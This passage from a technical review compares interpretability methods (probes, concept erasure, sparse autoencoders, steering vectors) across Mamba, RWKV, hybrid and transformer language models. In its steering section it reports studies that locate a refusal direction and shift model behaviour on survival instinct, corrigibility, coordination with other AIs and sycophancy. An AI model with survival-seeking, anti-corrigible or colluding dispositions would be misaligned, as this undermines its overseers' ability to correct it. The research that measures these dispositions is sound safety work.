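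In both models, the map did poorly for relations with many possible answers. The 50% threshold is also easier to reach when there are few, since guessing between two equally common answers already gives 50%. A replication should therefore compare each relation with its own random baseline, as Sharma and colleagues do in their plots. The results support linear maps for some relations in both architectures, but the map failed for most relations, which is a reason not to assume the strong form of the hypothesis in either.

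### Larger recurrent models and hybrids

By 2026, researchers had used linear probes on recurrent and hybrid models with up to about 8 billion parameters. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) probed for the semantic concept of whether a prompt asks for something harmful. Their main recurrent model was Falcon-Mamba-7B. Harmful and harmless prompts often differ in obvious vocabulary, so Bosco and Srinivasan built test pairs with the same templates and similar lengths. On these pairs, a probe given only surface features scored an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance, while a probe on the output of Falcon-Mamba's mixer scored 0.99.

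They also probed quantities inside the recurrence. A probe on the step size Δ, which controls how strongly a token updates the state, scored 0.95, while probes on the input and readout coefficients B and C scored 0.79 and 0.78. They could read harm from Δ in five base Mamba models from 130 million to 7 billion parameters, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.99. A probe on the residual stream of the transformer Llama-3.1-8B reached 1.00.

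The scores are near-perfect partly because the test prompts resemble the training prompts. When Bosco and Srinivasan left the hardest category of harm out of training, the Falcon-Mamba probe scored only 0.78 on it. A cross-architecture comparison should therefore include whole categories that were left out of training. Otherwise the probes for both models score close to 1, which hides any difference between them.

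Bosco and Srinivasan also moved a harm probe from Llama to Falcon-Mamba. They ran the same prompts through both models and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot stretch a weak direction into a strong one. The rotated probe scored 1.00 on the matched pairs and 0.75 on the omitted category. When they fitted the rotation on activations from different prompts, the score fell to 0.33. They conclude that the two models share the representation, but a rotation fitted on harmful and harmless prompts would tend to align the main direction separating the two kinds of prompt in each model, even if the representations had little else in common. The result is stronger evidence that both models have a harm direction than that the rest of their geometry agrees.

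Other probes have found a large gap between recurrent models and transformers. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) probed for the position of an answer in the context. In one task, the prompt contains 35 key–value pairs and asks for the value of one key. A linear probe on the last token predicts which of 11 possible positions held that key, so chance is 9.1%. In the other task, the prompt contains 13 documents, and the probe predicts which of seven possible positions held the document with the answer, so chance is 14.3%. The following models share their training corpus and tokenizer, and the accuracies are from each model's best layer.

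| Model | Sequence mixers | Key–value pairs | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Attention | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Mamba-2.8B | Recurrence | 70.7% | 46.5% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | Recurrence | 79.8% | 44.6% |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | Both | 99.9% | 58.8% |

A low probe score can mean that the information is missing or that it is present in a non-linear form. Missing information is the more likely explanation here, because probes on the recurrent models averaged over 90% when the key was near the end of the context, so these models can represent position linearly. For keys in the middle, the average fell to 40.7%, compared with 88.2% for transformers and 98.2% for hybrids. A recurrent state has a fixed size, so it may have lost those items. Comparing the probe's predictions with the model's answers would help test this. If the model retrieves the right value for a key whose position the probe fails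 to predict, forgetting does not explain the low score.

The same contrast appears outside this matched group. A 1.3-billion-parameter model made entirely of Gated DeltaNet layers reached 45.5% on key–value pairs, while Qwen3.5-2B, which adds attention to such layers, reached 97.2%. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hoang and colleagues note that their models have different training histories. Even so, hybrids are a poor substitute for pure recurrent models in a probe replication, because a good result in a hybrid may depend on its few attention layers.

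In all 21 models and both tasks, probe accuracy peaked before the output layer. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) similarly reports that probe accuracy typically rises to a middle layer and then declines in seven models, including ones with Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet layers. Probing only the last layer would therefore underestimate what these models encode.

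### Deleting the probe's direction

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. A common test is to delete the probe's direction while the model runs. If ŵ is the direction scaled to length 1, the ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ) ŵ

Researchers often interpret a large fall in task accuracy as evidence that the model needs the concept, and a fall near zero as evidence that it does not. Both interpretations assume that the ablation removed the concept from the layer. Jiang tested that assumption in five small architectures: a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks called LSTM and GRU. Each model had four layers and 128 coordinates, and Jiang trained four seeds of each on three tasks:

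- Parity: after each binary digit, say whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- Permutations: track the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements. There are six possible orders.
- Bracket depth: after each bracket, give the number of brackets that are still open, up to ten.

These tasks have an exact correct state at every position, which makes them easy to probe. Jiang trained a probe, deleted its direction, and then trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe was usually about as accurate as the first, so the deletion had not removed the information. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for bracket depth in the transformer's first layer and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for parity in Mamba's last layer. Across three tasks, five architectures and four seeds, the new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 comparisons. For tasks with more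 than two answers, a probe has several directions, and deleting all of them did not remove the information either.

Jiang explains this with two coordinates. Let y be the concept, equal to 1 or −1, and let the activation contain it twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate without any loss. Task accuracy collapses if the rest of the model reads the first coordinate and doesn't change if it reads the second. Since y is still in the activation either way, the change in accuracy only shows whether the model relied on the deleted copy.

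A real probe would usually use both copies, but deleting its direction can still leave much of the concept in place. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first copy and 0.2 in the second. The best probe gives more weight to the cleaner copy, with weights proportional to (4, 1), while the class means differ by (2, 2). Deleting the probe's direction leaves the means about 1.46 apart, with noise of only about 0.2 along the line between them, so a new probe is still almost always right.

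In Jiang's small models, deleting one direction reduced accuracy on bracket depth by close to a third, but on parity and permutations by no more than 4.9%. Without the refitted probe, one might conclude that the models use their representation of depth but not of parity.

Standardising the data can also produce a misleading probe direction. Many probing pipelines divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting the probe, so the probe's weights must be divided by the same standard deviations to return to the original space. If two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, standardised weights of (1, 1) become (0.1, 10). That direction lies almost entirely along a coordinate that barely varies, so removing it changes very little. Jiang found this problem in a pretrained Mamba-130M fine-tuned on parity, where the probe direction had no more variance than a random direction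 and deleting it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. Jiang discards single-direction results when the direction's variance is less than three times that of a random direction.

### Deleting every direction a probe can find

Iterative nullspace projection continues where the single deletion stops:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Delete its direction from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
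4. Repeat until no probe does better than chance, or until a fixed number of deletions.

In the noiseless example, the first probe reads only the first coordinate. After its direction is deleted, a second probe reads the second coordinate, and deleting that direction too leaves nothing for another probe to read. Removing the subspace formed by the deleted directions while the model runs tests whether the model can do the task without any of them.

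Large deletions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang also removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The relative drop is

(clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance)

The table gives the relative drop after erasure, with the drop from erasing a random subspace in parentheses. A drop of 1 means that the model fell to chance. The bracket depth results come from deleting 32 directions, because the full procedure removed most of the 128 dimensions, and deleting that many random directions was also destructive.

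| Architecture | Parity | Permutations | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.95 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.83 (0.04) |
| Mamba | 0.46 (0.00) | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.56 (0.03) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.67 (0.01) |
| LSTM | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.57 (0.28) |
| GRU | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.73 (0.14) |

For parity and permutations, the models depended heavily on directions that had looked irrelevant when deleted one at a time. This held in both attention-based and recurrent models, although the bracket results for LSTM and GRU are less convincing because random deletions caused larger drops there.

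Mamba's low average on parity has a standard deviation of 0.40 across seeds. In one seed, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, almost chance, yet the model still solved the task. That model therefore did not depend on a linear representation of parity at that layer. It may have used a non-linear representation or recomputed parity later.

Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and erased up to 256 of their 768 dimensions. On parity, erasure lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, while erasing random subspaces lowered it by 0.024 and 0.013. A model that starts at 99% on parity would fall to about 64% with a drop of 0.71. New probes still reached 54% in Pythia and 64% in Mamba, so the erasure was incomplete, and a complete one might have reduced accuracy further. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.35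 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba, too large to say that Mamba depends on these directions more than Pythia does. On bracket depth, erasing random subspaces lowered Pythia's relative accuracy by 0.42, which makes the comparison with the random control much weaker for that task.

For a concept with two classes, a faster way to remove linear information is to delete the direction of the difference between the class means, which makes the means equal. A logistic-regression probe trained on those activations then learns only a constant guess. In the noisy example above, removing (1, 1) achieves this in one step, while removing the probe's direction, (4, 1), does not. *LEACE* (2023) gives a closed formula for this kind of erasure that also accounts for correlations between coordinates. Its experiments removed part-of-speech information from Pythia and LLaMA transformers with up to 30 billion parameters,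 again with random subspaces of equal rank as the control. The method needs only activations and labels, so it can also be applied to Mamba's residual stream.

### The most readable layer and the most fragile one

On bracket depth, Jiang found that the layer with the best probe was not the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage in any of the three fine-tuned pretrained models. The layers in the table count from 0, and the drops are relative, in percent.

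| Model | Best probe layer | Probe accuracy | Drop at that layer | Most damaging layer | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 98.8% | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 98.8% | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 99.0% | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

Probe accuracy and the effect of deletion measure different things. Suppose an early layer contains one slightly noisy copy of the depth, and later layers clean it up and write it along several directions. A probe on the early layer makes a few errors, but deleting the only copy ruins the later computation. In a late layer, the probe is nearly perfect, but deleting one copy does little because others remain and because fewer blocks follow in which the damage can grow. This explanation fits the results, but Jiang's experiments do not establish it.

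The largest drops varied by 19 to 23 points across seeds, so their exact sizes are not reliably comparable between models. They were still at least 41 times the drops from random directions. In a replication, ablating only at the best probe layer would have shown almost no effect in Mamba, which researchers could have mistaken for a difference between architectures.

### From formal tasks to semantic concepts

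The erasure results do not settle whether Mamba uses its directions for semantic concepts such as truthfulness, sentiment and harm, because Jiang trained the models to compute parity and bracket depth, which have exact rules. Semantic concepts have fuzzy boundaries, and a pretrained model learns them only as far as they help it predict text.

The gap is visible even within the formal tasks. Jiang also probed Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B without fine-tuning. The probes decoded bracket depth with 73% and 76% accuracy, where chance is 9%, but parity with only 55% and 56%, where chance is 50%. Pretraining had apparently led the models to encode bracket structure but almost nothing about parity, so the parity directions in the erasure experiment came mostly from fine-tuning.

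A model's training target can also affect which concepts a probe can read. Jiang trained small models on identical bracket sequences, some to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and others to predict the depth. On a test set where simple counting scores 50%, a probe for bracket type at the third of four layers scored 96% in the transformer and 80% in Mamba when the models were trained to predict type. When they were trained to predict depth, it scored 54% and 50%.

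In a first attempt to repeat this at 1.4 billion parameters, Pythia and Mamba reached different accuracies on the training task, and the probe was near chance in Pythia but scored 81% in Mamba. When Jiang compared checkpoints with similar task accuracy, the probes scored 84% to 87% in both models. Matching task accuracy before probing fine-tuned models helps avoid mistaking such a gap for an architectural difference.

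For facts, the best evidence about use comes from swapping whole activations. Sharma and colleagues ran a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played" and then replaced the subject with Pelé, which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. During the Pelé run, they restored one activation from the original run and measured how much of the original answer's probability returned:

(p_restored − p_changed) / (p_original − p_changed)

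Across 400 facts, restoring Mamba's residual stream had strong effects in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, and in the later layers at the end of the prompt. Transformers show a similar pattern. These effects show that Mamba uses the activations at those places, but each restoration replaces the entire vector, so the experiment cannot show that a particular concept direction carries the fact.

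An erasure test for a semantic concept would need a behaviour that depends on the concept. For sentiment, that could be the probability the model assigns to "good" or "bad" after a film review. The researcher would erase sentiment from Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, check with new probes that it is gone, and compare the change in those probabilities with the change from erasing random subspaces of equal size. Accuracy on unrelated text should stay about the same, since a model that no longer works will also fail at the sentiment task.

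## Matching features between architectures with sparse autoencoders

A probe tests for a concept that the researcher chose in advance, so it cannot show how many of one model's concepts also exist in another. Sparse autoencoders can help. These small networks reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can train one on a transformer and another on Mamba, run the same text through both models, and look for directions in the two dictionaries that respond to the same tokens.

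### From activations to features

For an activation x, the autoencoder computes a strength for each feature i, then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i)

x̂ = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector w_i reads the feature, and d_i is the direction that the feature adds back. A feature "fires" on a token when its strength is above zero. Training adjusts all the vectors to minimise

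‖x − x̂‖² + γ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by γ, penalises the total strength of the features, so most stay at zero on any one token. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has coordinates. Suppose it contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two directions can rebuild the activation with strengths 3 and 4, which total 7, while the third can rebuild it alone with strength 5. The penalty is therefore lower for the third direction. If activations like (3, 4) appear whenever the text is in French, that direction becomes a French feature.

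Earlier studies of transformers compared individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward network. These neurons have no clear counterpart in Mamba, which merges its feed-forward network with its mixer. Neurons also often respond to several unrelated things. If one model has a neuron for French and brackets and another has a neuron for French and dates, the two neurons correlate poorly even though both models represent French.

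### Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained an autoencoder on the residual stream after every block of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. Each one expands 768 coordinates into 24,576 features. The two models share a tokenizer and a training corpus, so the researchers could compare features token by token. They recorded every feature's strength on 1 million tokens and gave each Pythia feature i the score

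ρ_i = max_j E[(v_i − μ_i)(u_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

Here v_i is the strength of the Pythia feature across the tokens, u_j is the strength of Mamba feature j, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations. The fraction is the Pearson correlation. The maximum is over all of the roughly 590,000 features in Mamba's layers.

The 2024 preprint used text from OpenWebText. For the published version, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used SlimPajama and obtained lower scores.

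| What the two sets of features come from | Mean score, 2024 preprint | Mean score, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, two autoencoder trainings | 0.81 | 0.806 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 | 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 | 0.681 |

Most of the gap between the score of 0.74 and a perfect score of 1 appears even when the architecture stays the same. Two autoencoders trained on the same model score only 0.81, because autoencoder training is partly random. Comparing Pythia with a second Pythia, which has different initial weights and a different order of training data, lowers the score to 0.76. Comparing it with Mamba, which differs in all these ways and also in architecture, lowers the score by only another 0.02. In the 2025 version this extra drop is 0.044, about half of the 0.081 drop from retraining Pythia.

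The comparison also needs a low baseline, since the best of 590,000 correlations will be above zero by chance. For the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's features against a random autoencoder with the same number of features and the same sparsity. They estimate that the mean score for this random match would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Neurons matched much less closely than autoencoder features. The mean score between Pythia's neurons and Mamba's nearest equivalent was 0.291, compared with 0.078 for a random baseline.

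The averages obscure the fact that some features have a much worse match in Mamba than in another transformer. In the 2025 version, more than 60% of Pythia features had a match score in Mamba within 0.05 of their score in the second Pythia, but roughly the middle 90% of the differences ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. Mamba's scores may also be slightly inflated, because its extra layers provide twice as many candidates for a chance match. The comparison uses only one pair of Pythia seeds, so it can't show how much the seed baseline varies.

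Wang and colleagues repeated the Mamba experiment on RWKV-169M and reached nearly the same conclusions, with slightly lower scores. The RWKV autoencoders may have trained less well, so they do not conclude from the lower scores that RWKV is less like a transformer than Mamba is. They report that the experiments added in the 2025 version, with 2.8-billion-parameter models and with TopK autoencoders, support the same conclusions.

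Matching features also tend to appear at similar fractional depths. A feature from layer l of Pythia, which has 12 layers, usually has its best match near layer 2l of Mamba, which has 24. This supports comparing the two models by fractional depth. The correspondence is looser near the input. When Wang and colleagues searched Pythia for matches to Mamba's features, those from Mamba's first seven layers mostly matched features in Pythia's first three. They conclude that simple features fill a larger share of Mamba's layers than of Pythia's.

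### Simple features match best

The highest scores mostly belong to features that fire on a single token, such as a particular word, prefix or punctuation mark. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from 1 to 5, based on the passages where it fired most strongly. A 1 means the feature fires on a single token, such as an opening bracket, and a 5 means it fires in varied contexts that share a theme, such as feelings of togetherness. Simpler features had higher scores. Most complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and features scoring below about 0.2 usually had no recognisable meaning.

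A complex feature can have a low correlation across models even when both models represent the concept. Suppose two features fire on the same two tokens out of 1,000, one with strengths 3 and 1 and the other with strengths 1 and 3. Their correlation is only 0.60. One matched pair in the study scored about 0.3. Automatic labeling described the Pythia feature as the concept of being, and the Mamba feature as the word "was" together with the pronoun or verb before it. These could be two versions of one concept or two different concepts, and we can't tell which from the score.

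Wang and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting each feature's score in the second Pythia from its score in Mamba. A feature that scores 0.4 in both probably scores low because it is complex, not because the architectures differ. The correction is sensible, but it works only where the second Pythia also has a recognisable match.

The mean score is therefore weak evidence about features for truthfulness, harm or deception, which are much more complex than single-token features. Reporting scores separately for each level of complexity is more useful.

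Single-token matches are also less impressive than they look, since even untrained models carry information about the input tokens. A good control would be to train autoencoders on an untrained Mamba and an untrained Pythia and measure how well their features match. The random autoencoder can't serve as this control because it has not learned any features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used a control of this kind for transformers, comparing autoencoders for Pythia-70M with ones trained on a randomised copy of the model.

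### Mamba stores a token one position late

Two models can have similar features and still move information differently. Wang and colleagues studied how Mamba-130M completes a repeated pair. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads. The first records at B's position that A came just before it, and the second uses that record to find B when A appears again.

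To find the equivalent in Mamba, they replaced one internal quantity at a time with its value from a run in which B was a different token. They let each replacement affect the output only along chosen paths and measured the change in B's score. Replacing layer 17's recurrent state just before the second A lowered the score by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. The same replacement in layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0, and in most other layers it had little effect.

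Wang and colleagues then traced where layer 17 gets this information. Replacing the input to its recurrence at B's position changed the score by at most 0.01, while replacing the input at the next token lowered it by 9.1 to 16.8. Layer 17's short convolution, which runs before the recurrence, combines A and B at the position after B. Mamba could have stored B without this delay, and they do not know why it doesn't. They saw the same one-token delay in a task where the model must recall which of two people receives an object.

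A researcher who probes or edits the input to Mamba's recurrence only at the token that expresses a concept could therefore miss the concept and wrongly conclude that the recurrent state does not store it. Testing the next position as well avoids this mistake.

### The claim of 99.98% alignment

Another study makes a much stronger claim of agreement. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of the features in a middle layer of Mamba-130M align with a feature in a middle layer of Pythia-70M. They used 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and ignored the strength of each feature, recording only whether it fired. They then scored pairs by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does:

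J = |M ∩ P| / |M ∪ P|

Each of 12,288 Mamba features was scored against 32,768 Pythia features, and its best score was kept. These best scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.412, and features scoring above 0.35 were counted as aligned.

Even the best match in the study, with a score of 0.412, is loose. If two features each fire on 1,000 tokens and share s of them, then J = s / (2,000 − s). At a score of 0.412, they share about 583 tokens, and each fires on another 417 without the other. At the threshold of 0.35, they share about 519, just over half. Nagaraj and colleagues chose this threshold after seeing the range of scores, and a threshold of 0.42 would have given an alignment of 0%. They describe their categories as partitions of the observed data, not as absolute standards.

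Whether 0.41 is better than chance depends on how often the features fire, which the paper does not report. If two unrelated features each fire on a fraction p of tokens, their expected score is about p / (2 − p). This is 0.00005 for features that fire on one token in 10,000, so a score of 0.41 between them would be strong evidence of a real match. But unrelated features that fire on 58% of tokens would also score about 0.41. If a Pythia feature is always on, its Jaccard similarity with any Mamba feature is the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature fires, so a Mamba feature would only need to fire on 41% of tokens to reach that score.

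The narrow range is a reason to suspect something of this sort. Wang and colleagues found scores from below 0.2 to nearly 1, with more than a quarter of Pythia features above 0.95. Correlation and Jaccard similarity are different measures, but a feature for an opening bracket should fire on nearly the same tokens in both models and score close to 1 on either measure. The highest score among the 12,288 features here is 0.412. Faint activations could be part of the explanation. Any activation above zero counts as firing, so a feature with one clear meaning may also fire weakly on thousands of unrelated tokens.

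A random baseline would help, and one could get it by shifting the Pythia activations several thousand tokens relative to Mamba's and searching for the best matches again. The shift leaves every firing rate unchanged, but the paired activations no longer come from the same token. Nagaraj and colleagues list a null distribution as future work. Until someone computes one, the 99.98% figure should carry almost no weight.

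The researchers found few differences. In one, a Mamba feature fires on web-address slashes, hyphens and capital letters inside foreign words, while its best match in Pythia fires only on line breaks after a time in a table. They suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine these patterns. But the Mamba dictionary has 16 features per coordinate and the Pythia dictionary has 64, and a smaller dictionary would also tend to merge unrelated patterns. The researchers acknowledge this problem and present their explanation as a hypothesis.

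### Other comparisons from 2026

By contrast, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5% of features transfer between Mamba-130M and the transformer GPT-2 Small, with an activation similarity of 0.78 and a functional similarity of 0.23. The appendix with these figures does not define the measures. The autoencoder compresses 768 coordinates to 230, so it produces a summary of the activations rather than a large dictionary of separate features. The 5% could reflect differences in training as easily as differences in architecture, because GPT-2 Small is not a matched partner for Mamba and the comparison has no second seed.

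In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four transformers instead of matching separate dictionaries. The transformers have 1 to 2 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. For each stretch of text, the models jointly determine which 128 of the 32,768 features are active. Each model has its own vectors for reading and writing the features, so a feature can have a different direction in each model but should have the same meaning in all of them.

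They then froze the dictionary and attached the hybrid Qwen3.5-2B, training only the hybrid's own reading and writing vectors and offsets. For half of this training, they reconstructed the hybrid's activations from features selected using the transformers, and for the other half from features selected using the hybrid itself. After training, with features selected using the hybrid alone, the dictionary explained 77.9% of the variance in its activations, or 97% of what an autoencoder trained only on that model explained. The median correlation between the hybrid's feature strengths and those of the transformers was 0.784, almost the same as among the four transformers.

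A set of features learned without any recurrent model can describe a hybrid's residual stream nearly as well as a set made for it. But training creates part of this agreement by pushing the hybrid towards the features selected for the transformers. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly optimises two of their three measures of sharing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a similar bias towards shared features in crosscoders, an older kind of joint dictionary. Among the four transformers, correlations were 1.8 times as high with the shared dictionary as with separate autoencoders matched afterwards, which gives some idea of how much the method affects the result.

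Ognev and colleagues' more demanding tests compared what features mean and how models use them. They searched for features of higher-level concepts with pairs of texts, and discarded most candidates because the features tracked a related topic instead. The remaining six, including one that responds to evaluation in two languages, also fired in the expected contexts in the hybrid. Scores for the effect of features on the output matched less closely, with a mean correlation of only 0.48 between pairs of the original transformers. As with probes, a good result in a hybrid might not hold for a pure recurrent model.

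*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's public collection of autoencoders for every layer of seven models, already makes a direct comparison possible. It covers the transformer Qwen3-1.7B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-2B, both with residual streams of 2,048 coordinates and dictionaries of about 32,000 features. Matching these features would avoid the unequal dictionaries in Nagaraj and colleagues' study, though the models were trained differently and neither has a second seed. *WriteSAE* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on the recurrent state itself, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) describes joint dictionaries for mixture-of-experts and dense models.

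### Matching features when the tool assumes linearity

A sparse autoencoder can only describe an activation as a sum of directions, whatever the model does, so finding such directions in Mamba does not test the linear representation hypothesis. Finding matching directions in Mamba and Pythia does not test it either, because the autoencoders would impose the same form on both models.

Suppose two models store the seasons at four points on a circle: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A dictionary with those four directions reconstructs each season exactly with a single feature, and the features of the two models match perfectly. But if later layers find the next season by making a quarter-turn around the circle, the models rely on the arrangement of the points, which a list of four separate features leaves out. Lan and colleagues cite work that found a similar arrangement in three transformers,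 where the features for the months form a circle.

Good reconstruction does not rule out such cases. Ognev and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each transformer, and these explained 81% to 87% of the variance. The remainder may contain concepts that the model encodes in some other way. Reconstruction scores can also be high when the data contain no concepts. In the LessWrong post *Features of SAEs are universal*, a baseline of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations reached 94% to 98%.

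Matching provides some evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis. Each feature's strength is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, with negative values set to zero, so it works like a linear probe trained without labels. When a feature has a clear meaning and a close match in the other model, the concept can be read along a direction in both models. Wang and colleagues' results support this for many simple concepts in Pythia and Mamba, far more than anyone has tested with labelled probes.

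The correlation score measures only when features fire and how strongly, not their directions d_i, so it cannot show whether two models arrange their concepts alike. Feature directions differ even between two seeds of one transformer. In experiments on nine Pythia-70M seeds, the same LessWrong post reports that from the second block onward, an autoencoder from one seed reconstructed another seed's activations less accurately than predicting the mean. After a fitted rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

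Lan and colleagues compare how two models arrange their features. They pair features by correlation, then compare the distances among the paired directions in each model, much as Jeong did for emotions. Using random pairings as the baseline, they found significant similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of transformers. The method needs only the two dictionaries and a shared tokenizer, so researchers could apply it to Wang and colleagues' autoencoders for Pythia and Mamba.

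## Steering recurrent and hybrid models by adding a vector

Two models with matching features respond to the same text in similar ways, but adding a vector along those features' directions may not change either model's behaviour. A steering experiment can test whether it does, usually by contrastive activation addition.

### How contrastive activation addition works

An earlier method, activation addition, takes a vector from a single pair of prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive activation addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position while the model generates text, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. A replication has five steps:

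1. Write paired prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter. The letter that matches the behaviour should be A in about half the questions. If it is A in 70% of them, the average keeps 40% of the difference between the letters themselves.
2. Record the residual stream at the answer letter and take the difference of means, which gives one vector per layer.
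3. Choose a layer, using questions that play no part in the final measurement.
4. Choose the multipliers. A range such as −3 to 3 shows whether a reversed push has the reverse effect and at what strength the model breaks down.
5. Measure the effect on new questions. Leave out the answer, add the vector, and record how likely the model is to choose the matching letter. Then repeat this with random vectors of the same length.

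Researchers often add the vector at the middle layer by default, which can fail. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) scored each layer by how well the unembedding could decode the concept there. Across 24 two-way concepts in five transformers, the highest score predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. In a demonstration on two small transformers, steering at the recommended layer changed the completions, while steering at the middle layer had no effect. This score would probably be misleading in Mamba's early layers, where the unembedding mostly returns the input token.

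### Seven behaviours in four models

Paulo and colleagues steered two recurrent models, Mamba-2.8b-slimpj and RWKV-5 7B, and two transformers, BTLM-3b-8k and Llama-2-7b-chat. They fine-tuned Mamba, RWKV and BTLM on the same chat data, while Llama already had its own chat training. They tested steering on seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, myopic reward (preferring sooner rewards), survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

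Steering had the largest effects in the middle layers of all four models. It changed the probability of the matching answer by at most about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. It barely changed sycophancy or refusal in either model. RWKV responded less than Llama, but positive and negative multipliers had more consistent effects across its layers. In Llama, stronger steering sometimes had less effect than weaker steering.

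Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because they compress the whole context into a small state. The residual-stream results do not support this, but the same method has some effect in both recurrent families, which is modest evidence that the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis holds for them. The gap between 0.15 and 0.2 is too small to attribute to architecture, especially as the two figures come from different behaviours. The comparison between RWKV and Llama is even less informative, because they differ in pretraining text, tokenizer and chat training.

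The reported effects are also larger than any single layer would give, because Paulo and colleagues selected the layer separately for each multiplier. For positive multipliers, they report the layer where the behaviour was most likely, and for negative multipliers, the layer where it was least likely. If a vector did nothing and the measured change at each layer were independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of 64 values, one for each layer of Mamba-2.8b, would average about 0.047 and the lowest about −0.047. The plot would then show a rise for positive multipliers and a fall for negative ones, as it would if steering worked.

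Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Noise of this size could produce much of a weak response, but not a shift of 0.15. Choosing one layer in advance and reporting every multiplier at that layer avoids this inflation.

### Steering is already unreliable in transformers

Steering barely changed sycophancy and refusal in Mamba, but this may not be due to the architecture, because steering is also unreliable in transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the transformers in the replication, on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Steering worked on average, but the size of the effect varied from question to question and was unreliable for many behaviours.

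That study also built vectors from seven types of prompt. For a given behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others. Rewording the prompts is therefore unlikely to make such behaviours much easier to steer. A low cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour is also weak evidence that either is wrong.

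Sycophancy may be hard to steer partly because the vector captures something else. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) describes an attempt to stop the transformer Qwen3-4B from caving, which means giving up a right answer when the user challenges it. The vector was the average activation when the model kept a right answer minus the average when it caved. Adding it at high strength at layer 18 made the model stick to its answers whether or not they were right. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but the rate at which the model corrected its wrong answers also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, so overall accuracy did not change. At layers 24 and 28, the vector had no systematic effect at the strengths tested.

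The signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used to predict steerability can help researchers replicating the work on Mamba distinguish a poorly estimated vector from a concept that the model does not represent linearly. In tests on artificial activations with a known concept direction, they found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the ratio and how well the mean difference recovered that direction. Computing the ratio requires only the activations used to build the vector. If it is low in Mamba, a noisy estimate could explain weak steering. If it is as high as in a matched transformer and steering still fails, an architectural explanation becomes more plausible.

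### Adding a vector to the recurrent state

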